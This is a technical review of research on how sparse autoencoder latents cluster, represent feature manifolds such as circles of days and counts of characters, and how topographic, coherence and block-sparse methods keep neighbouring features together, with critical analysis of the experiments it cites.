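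Dorrell's conditions help explain why splitting happens. If a latent for Labradors is active only when a latent for dogs is, the pair is not a stable solution. The SAE can do better with a latent for each breed. It can also keep the dog latent but turn it off on Labradors, which researchers call absorption. The Labrador latent then has to represent the dog feature too, which should bring the two directions closer together. *A is for Absorption* (2024) documents such gaps in latents for words' first letters and reports that splitting is more frequent when an SAE uses fewer latents at a time.

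*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* also describes training a second SAE on the directions of the first. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures", among others. Latents for other scientists would presumably share the "scientist" part, which would place them near the Einstein latent. This nearness reflects meaning, but it may come from shared parts rather than from a region for scientists.

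Splitting explains small, tight groups better than it explains lobes, since each of the two largest lobes contains thousands of latents. Some small groups may also be pieces of a feature manifold, a curve or surface that represents a continuous quantity. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes a search for such features among latents with high cosine similarity to each other.

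### Neighbourhoods in other models

Related latents also cluster in other models and other types of SAE. *Llama Scope* (2024) started from a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to historical disasters and collected its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in three SAEs that differed in size or design. All 36 latents in the resulting group concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters or similar threats. The paper warns that cosine similarity does not directly measure similarity of meaning, although latents with high cosine similarity tended to have similar meanings. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a coarser division, in which the residual stream seemed to consist of two separate subspaces. Clustering is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one SAE, but neither paper repeats the test that Li and colleagues ran on their lobes.

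Latents with the same function may also not share a direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines 239 latents from Gemma 2 2B that recur in tasks such as copying or looking up information in the prompt. It measures their effects on the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. For 159 of them, the effects fitted none of the geometric patterns tested, such as a single direction or a plane. Li and colleagues use "functional" to describe lobes whose latents are active in the same documents, which is a much weaker condition than having the same function.

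### Tools for exploring neighbourhoods

Neuronpedia is a public website that shows short descriptions of individual latents from several open models. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* presents a tool that takes a user's list of concepts and retrieves latents whose Neuronpedia descriptions have similar meanings. The tool then covers the latents' directions with overlapping balls, draws each ball as a dot, and connects two dots if their balls share a latent. Because the balls are in the original space, the connections avoid the distortions of a flat map.

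The researchers tried the tool on Gemma 2 2B with 1,448 everyday concepts. Latents for food and for electronic devices were mixed together in the early layers and more separate in the later ones. One dot contained latents for sugar, honey and bees, linking food to animals. Searching for "fox" consistently returned latents about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. This may be due to the word "fox", since the news channel has little to do with wolves. The researchers present only a few such cases, which illustrate what a user can find but don't show how reliable the neighbourhoods are.

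Some tools group latents by co-occurrence instead. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores every pair of latents by how much knowing whether one is active reduces uncertainty about the other. It keeps the top 1% of pairs and finds 814 tightly connected clusters of at least four latents. A viewer for examining training data displays these clusters.

### Groups that work together

Researchers can test whether a group of latents has a function by changing its activity. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups that span the layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each prompt, they took the most active latents at each token and connected those in adjacent layers whose activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt. They left out latents that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text.

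When Deng and colleagues silenced the group of latents for China and amplified the group for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja". These swaps succeeded 96% of the time for facts about countries, 75% for translating words and 48% for changing verbs. They chose some groups by checking their effects on the model's output, so the results don't mean that every co-active group has a clear function. They also found the Neuronpedia descriptions unreliable, which is a problem for any tool that finds latents by description. For example, none of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

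Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to a whole model. They ran questions and answers from many benchmarks through Gemma 2 2B and recorded each latent's average activation on each sentence of the answers. After removing latents that were rarely active or unselective, they assigned each remaining latent $j$ to the group, or "parcel", $p$ with the lowest cost:

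$$J(j,p) = 1 - \cos(z_j, \mu_p) + 0.01\sum_\ell r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell - \ell_j|$$

Here $z_j$ is a compressed version of the latent's response profile, and $\mu_p$ is the average profile of the parcel. The cosine therefore compares the latents' responses rather than their directions. The last term slightly favours parcels whose latents come from nearby layers, where $\ell_j$ is the latent's layer and $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the parcel in layer $\ell$. Sun and colleagues chose 270 parcels after trying numbers from 10 to 300. The score they used depended mostly on how accurate and distinct the parcels' descriptions were, largely as judged by a language model.

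The texts that most activated a parcel had an average similarity of 0.638 to one another and 0.433 to the top texts of other parcels. Any sensible grouping by response should show this difference, because it puts latents that respond to the same sentences together. A harder test involved 40 datasets not used to build the parcels. The parcels' descriptions predicted which parcels would be most active better than descriptions based on random groups, single units or keywords did. Sun and colleagues also matched parcels to those of two other models, and matched parcels had more similar activity than random pairs. Since they matched parcels by description, this mainly shows that the models have groups for similar topics.

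The parcels also helped detect false answers. A detector based on them averaged 0.681 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.840 for the larger Gemma 2 9B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores were higher than those of the other methods Sun and colleagues tried. Strengthening some parcels and suppressing others raised the smaller model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%.

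Sun and colleagues call the parcels "non-spatial", unlike regions of the cortex, and a parcel can include latents from many layers. None of the controls in the prediction test grouped latents by direction, so it is unclear whether the latents in a parcel are also neighbours in activation space, or whether grouping neighbours would have worked as well.

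## Continuous features and dictionaries that keep neighbours together

Some groups of similar latents are probably pieces of a feature manifold. A language model may represent the days of the week, or the possible lengths of a line of text, as points along a curve in activation space. Nearby points on the curve stand for similar values, so nearness has a clearer meaning here than between, say, a latent for brackets and one for indentation. Ordinary SAEs split the curve into many latents without recording which ones are next to each other. Several newer dictionaries are designed to preserve that information.

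### Days in a circle

Researchers for *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* looked for manifolds in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B:

1. They grouped an SAE's latents by the cosine between their directions.
2. For each group, they reconstructed the model's activations from that group's latents alone.
3. They plotted the results along the directions of greatest variation and looked for shapes that don't break down into simpler features.

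A two-dimensional shape can be split into simpler features if some rotation makes its two coordinates independent, or if it mixes features that never occur together. A circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates are dependent under every rotation, because knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other.

In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order, and in Mistral the days and months did too. An automatic score for shapes that are hard to break down into simpler ones ranked GPT-2's three circles 9th, 28th and 15th respectively among 1,000 groups. The researchers could interpret few of the other high-scoring groups, and they don't know whether manifolds are rare or their method missed them.

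To test whether the models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 such questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

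The circle for days of the week also represents values between the days. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on Tuesday" mapped to the Monday side of Tuesday, and "very late on Tuesday" mapped to the Wednesday side.

### Counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. Because the model receives tokens and can't see the page, it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits.

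The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each character count. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95% of their variance. Removing those directions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation within the six directions with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

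A curve is a compromise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take up 150 dimensions, while a single straight line would allow too few kinds of calculation. Comparing two numbers shows what a line can't do. Suppose the model places the count $c$ and the line width $w$ on a circle, at angles $\theta_c$ and $\theta_w$ proportional to their values. Their dot product is

$$(\cos\theta_c, \sin\theta_c)\cdot(\cos\theta_w, \sin\theta_w) = \cos(\theta_c - \theta_w)$$

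which depends only on the difference between them. If an attention head first rotates one of the points by a fixed angle, the product peaks when a certain number of characters remain. On a straight line the product would simply be $cw$, which has no such peak. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the real, more complicated curves in this way. Different heads peak at different numbers of remaining characters, and together they give a precise estimate.

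The shape of the curve is not enough to make a model count well. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to place its counts on an idealized helix. That model's line-breaking error was 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for a model fine-tuned directly on line breaking.

### Distance along the curve

Straight-line distance in activation space understates how far apart distant values are. If the months lie on a circle with a radius of 1, the straight-line distance is 0.52 from January to February and 2 from January to July, less than four times as far. Along the circle, the distances are 0.52 and 3.14, a ratio of six to one, which matches the calendar gaps of one month and six months.

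Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, prove that distances along a manifold match distances between concepts under two assumptions. One is that each value of the concept has its own point, and that the points vary continuously with the value. The other is that, for values a short distance $d$ apart, the cosine between their representations depends only on that distance:

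$$\cos = g(d^2), \quad g'(0) < 0$$

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos$. For small $d$, the cosine is about $1 + g'(0)d^2$, so the distance between the vectors is about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$. Every short step in the concept therefore becomes a step of proportional length on the manifold, and adding up the steps gives

$$L_{\text{manifold}} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L_{\text{concept}}$$

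For example, if the cosine between two years falls as $1 - 0.02d^2$, the factor is 0.2 and a path of ten years has length 2.

The theory depends mostly on the second assumption, which requires similarity to fall at the same rate everywhere. A model that placed 1944 and 1945 further apart than 1904 and 1905 would violate it. Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2 places the years of the twentieth century in almost perfect order along its curve, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Correct order is a weaker property than even spacing, but they also compared the distances themselves and regard the results as support for the theory. Their plots show that Mistral's circles of days and months bend through a third dimension, which earlier two-dimensional plots had hidden.

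Distances along the curve also seem to matter for a model's behavior. For days and months, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along the manifold in activation space correlate strongly with the corresponding distances in the model's output probabilities.

### How a dictionary covers a curve

A latent has a fixed direction and can't follow a curve, so SAEs usually cover a curve with many latents, each active on one stretch of it. Gurnee and colleagues, who used a dictionary similar to an SAE, found ten latents for the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The latents for higher counts covered longer stretches. At most counts two latents were active, and their relative strengths showed where the count lay between them.

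The researchers compare these latents to place cells, brain cells that each fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Sparsity seems to produce this pattern. *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder* (2024) reports that most units of sparse autoencoders trained on images responded to one or two places. Units of autoencoders trained without the sparsity objective did not, although their layer as a whole carried as much information about position.

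Latents are numbered arbitrarily, so putting these in order means sorting them by the value at which each one is most active.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied the simplest case by training SAEs on points from a circle. Training penalized the sum of the latents' strengths. If neighbouring latents are an angle $\delta$ apart, reconstructing a point halfway between them takes strengths that add up to $1/\cos(\delta/2)$, while a point exactly on a latent's direction needs a strength of only 1. For evenly spaced latents, this gives:

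| Latents on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Sum of strengths at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.08 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

Adding latents therefore keeps lowering the loss, but by smaller and smaller amounts. In the experiment, SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents.

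Michaud and colleagues worry that common manifolds could use up latents that rarer features need. Suppose a curve is present in 10% of inputs, and one more latent would lower the loss on those inputs by 0.01. That would lower the average loss by 0.001. Using the latent for a feature that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, with a loss of 1 when the SAE misses it, would lower the average loss by at most 0.0001, so training would favour using the extra latent for the curve. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

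This may not happen in real models. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not divide the shape into ever smaller pieces, and the loss levelled off early. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* describes GPT-2's circle of days as closer to a cone, with the strength of the feature as its radius, so its points do vary in this way. This suggests that SAEs would not keep dividing it either, but Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

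### What real dictionaries capture

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In compact capture, the same few latents are active everywhere on the manifold and serve as its coordinates. In shattering, each region has its own latents. In dilution, which lies between these extremes, many latents are active over partly overlapping regions.

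They first trained SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. Compact capture worked best when the SAE could use about four latents at a time. The shapes shattered when it could use fewer and became diluted when it could use more.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as temperature, colour and age. For each manifold, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold's variance they reconstructed together. This share kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so the SAEs had preserved the shapes but spread each one across many latents. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of temperature, where a latent for cold weather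 covers one end of the manifold and a latent for extreme heat covers the other.

The comparison with place cells is only approximate, because not every latent covers a single stretch. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit, which were active for one year in every ten, and others that carried information about the decade.

If the pieces of a manifold are scattered through the dictionary, someone has to collect them. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model of which latents are active together:

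$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if not, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to be active together once the model has accounted for all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Either sign can indicate a shared manifold. Latents for Monday and Thursday, for example, could share a manifold but would rarely be active on the same token.

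The couplings separated latents for colours, days and temperature, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is. Cosines between the latents' directions did not separate them, even though the search that found the circles of days and months relied on cosines. The comparison used only three latents per concept, too few to show which measure is better. Using the couplings, the researchers also found a manifold they had not looked for, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still regard regrouping latents after training as a workaround, because latents with mixed roles make the groups less distinct.

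### Three kinds of neighbour

Building neighbourhoods into the dictionary could make this regrouping unnecessary. The methods that attempt it do not all make the same thing local:

- Topographic component analysis, topographic autoencoders and the coherence loss organize neighbouring latents, so that similar latents are near each other on a grid or in how they respond.
- Block-sparse featurizers organize latents into groups that switch on together. The groups have no order, and neither do the latents within a group.
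- SPATIAL-SAE links neighbouring patches of an image. It encourages the same latents to be active on adjacent patches, but the latents themselves have no neighbours.

### Neighbouring latents that share their variance

Independent component analysis (ICA) describes data as a sum of components that are as independent as possible, but some dependence usually remains. In photographs, detectors for edges of the same tilt at slightly different positions tend to respond strongly to the same images, although the signs of their responses vary so much that the responses are nearly uncorrelated. *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki, 2001) uses this dependence between response strengths to arrange the components on a grid.

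The method first rescales the data to vary equally in all directions. It then looks for perpendicular directions $w_i$ that maximize

$$\sum_t \sum_j G\Big(\sum_i h(i,j)\,(w_i^\top x_t)^2\Big)$$

where $x_t$ is an input and $h(i,j)$ is 1 if components $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid, or the same component, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum is the total energy in the neighbourhood of $j$. A typical choice for $G$ is the negative square root, which rewards concentrating energy in few neighbourhoods.

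For example, six components could be arranged in a ring, with each neighbourhood consisting of a component and the two beside it. If only two components respond, each with energy 1, and they are side by side, the six neighbourhoods have energies of 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the objective is −4.83. If they are on opposite sides of the ring, every neighbourhood has an energy of 1 and the objective is −6. Components that respond strongly to the same inputs therefore end up together.

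On patches of photographs, the method produces a map on which the position, orientation and fineness of the preferred edges change smoothly. Reconstruction is exact when there are as many components as dimensions in the data, so the map adds no reconstruction error. But the method can't have more components than dimensions, so it can't learn the large dictionaries that superposition requires. The work was a model of V1, not a tool for interpreting neural networks.

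Keller and Welling (2021) brought the idea to deep networks in *Topographic VAEs learn Equivariant Capsules*. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an image as a set of random variables and reconstructs the image from them. In the topographic version, each latent is

$$t_i = \frac{z_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sum_j W_{ij}u_j^2}}$$

where $\mu$ is a learned constant, all the $z$ and $u$ follow independent normal distributions before the network sees an image, and $W_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours. Neighbouring latents share much of their denominator, so they tend to be large at the same time. Training maximizes the usual objective for such models, with one penalty for each set of variables:

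$$\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(x \mid t)] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \text{KL}\big(q(u \mid x)\,\|\,p(u)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the KL terms measure how far the encoder's distributions depart from normal ones.

On handwritten digits, the latents were organized by the digit's class, width and style. For sequences of images, Keller and Welling also shifted the neighbourhoods from one frame to the next, so that a steady rotation of the digit moved the activity steadily around a ring of latents. The order of the latents then corresponds to a real transformation of the input, unlike the numbering in an ordinary SAE. The experiments used small, simple images and did not test whether people could interpret the latents more easily.

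*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) presents ordering and clustering the latents as optional additions to a dictionary for manifolds, but does not focus on them.

### The coherence loss

Latents can also have an orderly arrangement without a grid. Huml, Tasissa and Ba (2023), in *Sparse, Geometric Autoencoder Models of V1*, penalize each latent by its strength multiplied by the squared distance between its direction and the input. This discourages the model from describing an input with distant latents, so each latent specializes in a region of the input space. The penalty succeeded in its aim of making the model's units more closely resemble cells recorded in macaques.

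Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, make a stronger demand. Sparsity limits how many inputs a latent responds to, but those inputs can still be unrelated. The coherence loss requires them to be close together. It works on a table $M$ of non-negative activations, with one row $r_i$ per input and one column per latent. For latent $j$, it computes

$$\text{spread}_j = \sum_i v_i\,\|r_i - m_j\|^2, \quad v_i = \frac{M_{ij}^2}{\sum_k M_{kj}^2}$$

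where $m_j$ is the average of the rows with weights $v_i$. A latent equally active on two inputs that are 2 apart has a spread of 1. If the inputs are 0.2 apart, the spread is 0.01.

The loss applies the same calculation to each input, so that the latents active on that input must have similar response profiles. Two further terms make sure that each input is described well by at least one latent and that each latent is needed for at least one input. Gaukstad and colleagues prove that if all four quantities are small, and averaging does not stretch distances, the latents form nearly the same shape as the data. For example, when the inputs come from a circle, the latents also form a circle.

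They compared the loss with an ordinary autoencoder and one with a sparsity penalty, using points from two separate circles and images of a rotated digit 6:

| | Ordinary | Sparsity penalty | Coherence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circles: latents that favour one range of angles | 43% | 52% | 100% |
| Two circles: latents that respond mainly to one circle | 0% | 1% | 90% |
| Rotated digit: latents that favour one range of angles | 44% | 63% | 100% |
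| Rotated digit: reconstruction error | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

Reconstruction got only slightly worse. The other rows mostly confirm that training produced the property the loss rewards, because a latent that responds to a compact region of a circle must respond more strongly to a particular range of angles.

With two rotating digits, 3 and 7, some runs produced a separate circle for each digit. Other runs merged them into one circle, so the latents showed the angle but not which digit it was. Both solutions satisfy the loss. Adding a sparsity penalty reliably produced separate circles.

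Gaukstad and colleagues also trained small BERT models from scratch, with 256 features for each word and a vocabulary of 2,000 words. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the ten words that most activated each feature and asked whether all ten belonged to one category, such as years or kinship terms. It judged an average of 87.6 features interpretable in models trained with the coherence loss, and none in a control that only required non-negative values. The coherence loss had a negligible effect on the models' performance.

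This is better evidence, since the loss doesn't use categories. But related words already lie close together in such a model, so a loss that makes each feature cover a compact region will tend to produce groups of related words. About two thirds of the features still failed the test, and no people rated any of the features. The control had no sparsity penalty either, so the result doesn't show that the coherence loss works better than an SAE.

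### Groups of latents

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace the single latent with a block of several. Their block-sparse featurizers approximate an activation as

$$a \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g$$

where $D_g$ holds the $b$ directions of block $g$, $z_g$ holds $b$ numbers, and $S$ is the small set of active blocks. The length of $z_g$ indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its direction indicates where on the manifold the input lies. With two directions per block, the codes (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have a length of 5, so they describe equally strong features with different values. An ordinary SAE would need a separate latent for each stretch of the manifold.

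In two of the three versions, the featurizer keeps only the longest blocks. The third shortens every block and drops any whose length reaches zero. The featurizer allows negative numbers in a block because a rule like ReLU would cut off part of the space, and with it part of the manifold.

On artificial mixtures of known shapes, the best-matching block recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, close to the maximum possible 99%. A standard SAE recovered about 53%. However, the data came from the same model of sparse, low-dimensional shapes that the method assumes.

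On DINOv3, a vision model, larger blocks gave better reconstruction. They also use more numbers per active block, so Fel and colleagues compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Grouping directions into blocks reduces the bits needed to specify which ones are active. Choosing 10 of 1,000 four-direction blocks takes about 78 bits, while choosing 40 of 4,000 separate latents takes about 319, and either way there are 40 numbers left to transmit. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even 16-direction blocks used only about three directions on average.

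The blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single latents did. Their activation maps across an image were smoother too, by a factor of about five in one comparison using blocks of four directions, although nothing in the method links neighbouring patches.

As another check, the researchers used the image classifier InceptionV1, which has a well-known family of units that detect curves, each for a narrow range of orientations. SAE latents divide up the orientations in the same way, but a single block covered them all. Three periodic patterns, which repeat once, twice and three times per full turn, accounted for 89% of that block's variance. In DINOv3, one block tracked how much sunlight fell on an object and another tracked shadows, for all twelve objects tested.

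Fel and colleagues explored a block in the image generator SDXL by fitting a Kohonen map to it and generating an image for each position. Neighbouring positions gave similar images, such as hats that changed gradually. The map's axes had no clear meaning. The directions within a block have none either, because rotating them leaves the feature unchanged. A user has to find the main directions of variation and look at examples, which is more work than reading one label per latent. The tests did not measure how well people do this, and the researchers suspect that blocks would be a poor match for language or video.

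### Neighbouring patches

Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and an ordinary SAE encodes each patch separately. Its loss would be the same if someone shuffled the patches. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that this is why a latent for grass, for example, often has holes in its activation map where there is plainly grass. Their SPATIAL-SAE splits each patch's code into a smooth part $s_i$, which should resemble that of the neighbouring patches, and a local part $r_i$ for edges and small objects:

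1. Estimate the smooth part of a patch from its neighbours, without using the patch itself.
2. Subtract what the smooth part reconstructs.
3. Encode the remainder as the local part.

Besides the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity, training adds the penalty

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\big(\|s_i - s_j\|^2 - \|r_i - r_j\|^2\big) + \kappa\sum_i\|r_i\|^2\Big]$$

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring patches, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of their link, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a row of four patches with links of strength 1, a smooth latent with the strengths 1, 1, 0, 0 adds 1 to the first sum, while the scattered pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 adds 3. The local part has the opposite preference, and the term with $\kappa$ stops it from growing without limit.

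Mencattini and colleagues tested the design on artificial images with known concepts, adding it to four types of SAE. The table gives the share of matched comparisons that SPATIAL-SAE won:

| Type of SAE | Detecting where concepts are present | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 100% | 100% |

Three of the four types recovered concepts better but reconstructed activations worse. Adding the spatial penalty to the two-part design raised the detection score by up to 6.9 percentage points, so the split into two parts does not explain the whole gain.

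They then used activations from DINOv2, a vision model, on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. For TopK, the best latent for each class went from 57.5% to 65.4% of a trained classifier's score. A measure of how consistently the codes follow object boundaries rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The second result is less surprising, because the penalty directly encourages codes that are uniform within regions.

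The loss in reconstruction quality was mostly in fine detail. The fraction of variance explained by the ordinary SAE was 0.11 higher for patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 higher for the finest patterns. Mencattini and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff because most concepts cover whole regions, but it would be a bad one for someone looking for a small object or a subtle mark.

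Ratings of the activation maps, and of whether each latent stood for a single concept, also improved for all four types of SAE. The ratings came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told which method had produced each map. Smoother maps may look more meaningful whatever they contain, so a useful control would be to also rate ordinary SAE maps blurred after training. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) groups image patches to address the same fragmentation in models that combine images and text.

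## Tests of whether locality makes a network easier to interpret

Researchers who give a network a spatial layout often suggest that the layout will make the network easier to interpret. This could mean that single units become easier to understand, that the units behind a behaviour sit closer together, or that interventions on those units work better. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

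Renumbering the units in a layer can bring those behind a behaviour together without changing what they compute or what happens when someone silences them. A layout can therefore improve interventions only if training the network to have it changes what the units compute, or if it helps someone find the right units.

There is good evidence that training can bring related units together, such as *TopoLM*'s noun and verb clusters and the small circuits that brain-inspired modular training made visible. There is less reason to expect it to make individual units easier to interpret, because neighbouring units can satisfy a spatial loss even if each responds to unrelated things, such as dogs and teapots.

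Gaukstad and colleagues argue that some brain cells are easy to interpret because each responds in only a limited range of situations. A head-direction cell, for example, is active only when an animal faces a certain range of directions, so the active cells reveal the animal's heading. This kind of locality doesn't depend on where a cell is in the tissue.

### An experiment on all three claims

Ranka and colleagues tested all three claims on ViT-S, a small vision transformer with 12 blocks. They trained it on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training photographs in 100 classes. In each block, they arranged the 384 outputs of the attention layer on a 16 by 24 sheet and added a spatial loss:

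$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \|w_i - w_j\|^2$$

The sum runs over pairs of adjacent units, and $w_i$ is the list of unit $i$'s incoming weights. For each of three values of $\alpha$, the researchers trained three networks from different random starting weights.

They call this loss TopoLoss, but unlike the published TopoLoss, which uses cosines, a network can lower it by shrinking all its weights. That did not happen here, since the typical size of the affected weights grew by 27% at the strongest setting. But because the two losses differ, the results may not apply to TopoNets.

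The main results were:

| | No spatial loss | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Monosemanticity of units | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Patching ratio | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Average grid distance between patched units | 10.599 | 10.525 | 9.948 |
| Active SAE latents per token | 1,273.9 | 1,306.4 | 1,133.8 |
| Directions that hold 95% of the variance | 166.7 | 158.3 | 142.3 |

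### Single units stayed as mixed as before

Monosemanticity is the degree to which a unit responds to a single concept. Ranka and colleagues measured it from the way each unit's activation was spread over the 100 classes:

$$M = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of that spread, which is zero when all the activation falls on one class and $H_{\max}$ when every class gets an equal share. A unit that responds equally to $k$ of the 100 classes and to no others scores $1 - \log k/\log 100$, so a unit that responds to ten classes this way scores 0.5.

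The average score was 0.234 without the spatial loss and 0.236 with the strongest spatial loss. Both correspond to a unit that responds equally to about 34 classes. The share of units scoring above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, but in a layer of 384 units this is a change from one unit to three.

The measure treats only the 100 classes as concepts, a limitation that Ranka and colleagues acknowledge. A unit that responds to fur or wheels might be clear to a person, yet it would score low because many classes have those features. In a better test, people would describe units from both kinds of network without knowing which network each unit came from. So far, there is no sign that this loss made single units clearer.

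### The patched units did not form a patch

To find out which units matter, Ranka and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one input's run into another's and measures the effect on the output. They did this for 20 randomly chosen classes:

1. Find the 16 units that are most active for the class.
2. Copy their activations from an image of that class into the network's run on an image of another class.
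3. Measure the average absolute change in the network's output scores.
4. Divide it by the change from patching 16 random units.

The ratio was 1.68 in the ordinary networks, so very active units had more influence than random ones even without a map. The ratio rose to 2.79 with the strongest spatial loss. Ranka and colleagues conclude that "topographic clusters" are causally sufficient for predicting a class.

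However, they chose the 16 units by activation, not position. When they measured the distances afterward, the units were on average only 6.1% closer together than in the ordinary networks. The average distance between them was 9.9 grid steps, compared with 10.6 for random units and 2.1 for a compact 4 by 4 block, so they were still scattered over most of the sheet.

The results at $\alpha = 0.1$ are even harder to explain by closeness. More than half of the total increase in the ratio had already occurred, bringing it to 2.27, but the units were not significantly closer together than in the ordinary networks (p = 0.661). Something else must have caused at least that part of the increase.

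Activation size is one possible explanation. The method selects the most active units, and copying a large activation usually changes more than copying a small one. If the spatial loss made activations more unequal, the ratio could rise without any change in what the units represent. Comparing the selected units with other units with similarly large activations would test this.

The ratio also doesn't measure sufficiency. It uses absolute changes, so a fall in a score counts as much as a rise, and it can be large even when the effect is small if patching random units has almost no effect. Patching 16 units would show that they are sufficient for "dog" only if it made the network answer "dog".

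The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.0001 suggests. That test treats 60 combinations of class and network as independent, although each network contributes 20 of them. When Ranka and colleagues averaged over classes and compared networks, the p-value was 0.082. This mostly reflects the small number of networks, since the ratio was above 2.5 in all three with the strongest loss. A fourth comparison that left the average difference and its spread unchanged would have lowered the p-value to about 0.03.

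A smaller transformer with four layers did not show the same pattern. Its ratio was 1.19 without the loss, 1.42 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1.12 at $\alpha = 1$. Ranka and colleagues trained only one such network per setting, and it differed from ViT-S in several ways, so the reason for the different pattern is unclear.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the important units moved closer together. It provides little evidence about whether a map makes interventions work better, because none of the interventions targeted a region of the map.

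### Fewer active latents

Ranka and colleagues also trained SAEs on the sixth block's attention output. With the strongest spatial loss, the average number of active latents per token fell by 11%, and the share of latents that were almost never active rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, with some reservations.

The figures don't match the SAE described, which has 2,048 latents and keeps only the 32 strongest for each token. Its average number of active latents can't exceed 32, but the reported average is above 1,100. A separate analysis used an SAE with 1,536 latents and a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed limit, and between 1,189 and 1,316 of its latents were active. The main figures may have come from an SAE of that kind.

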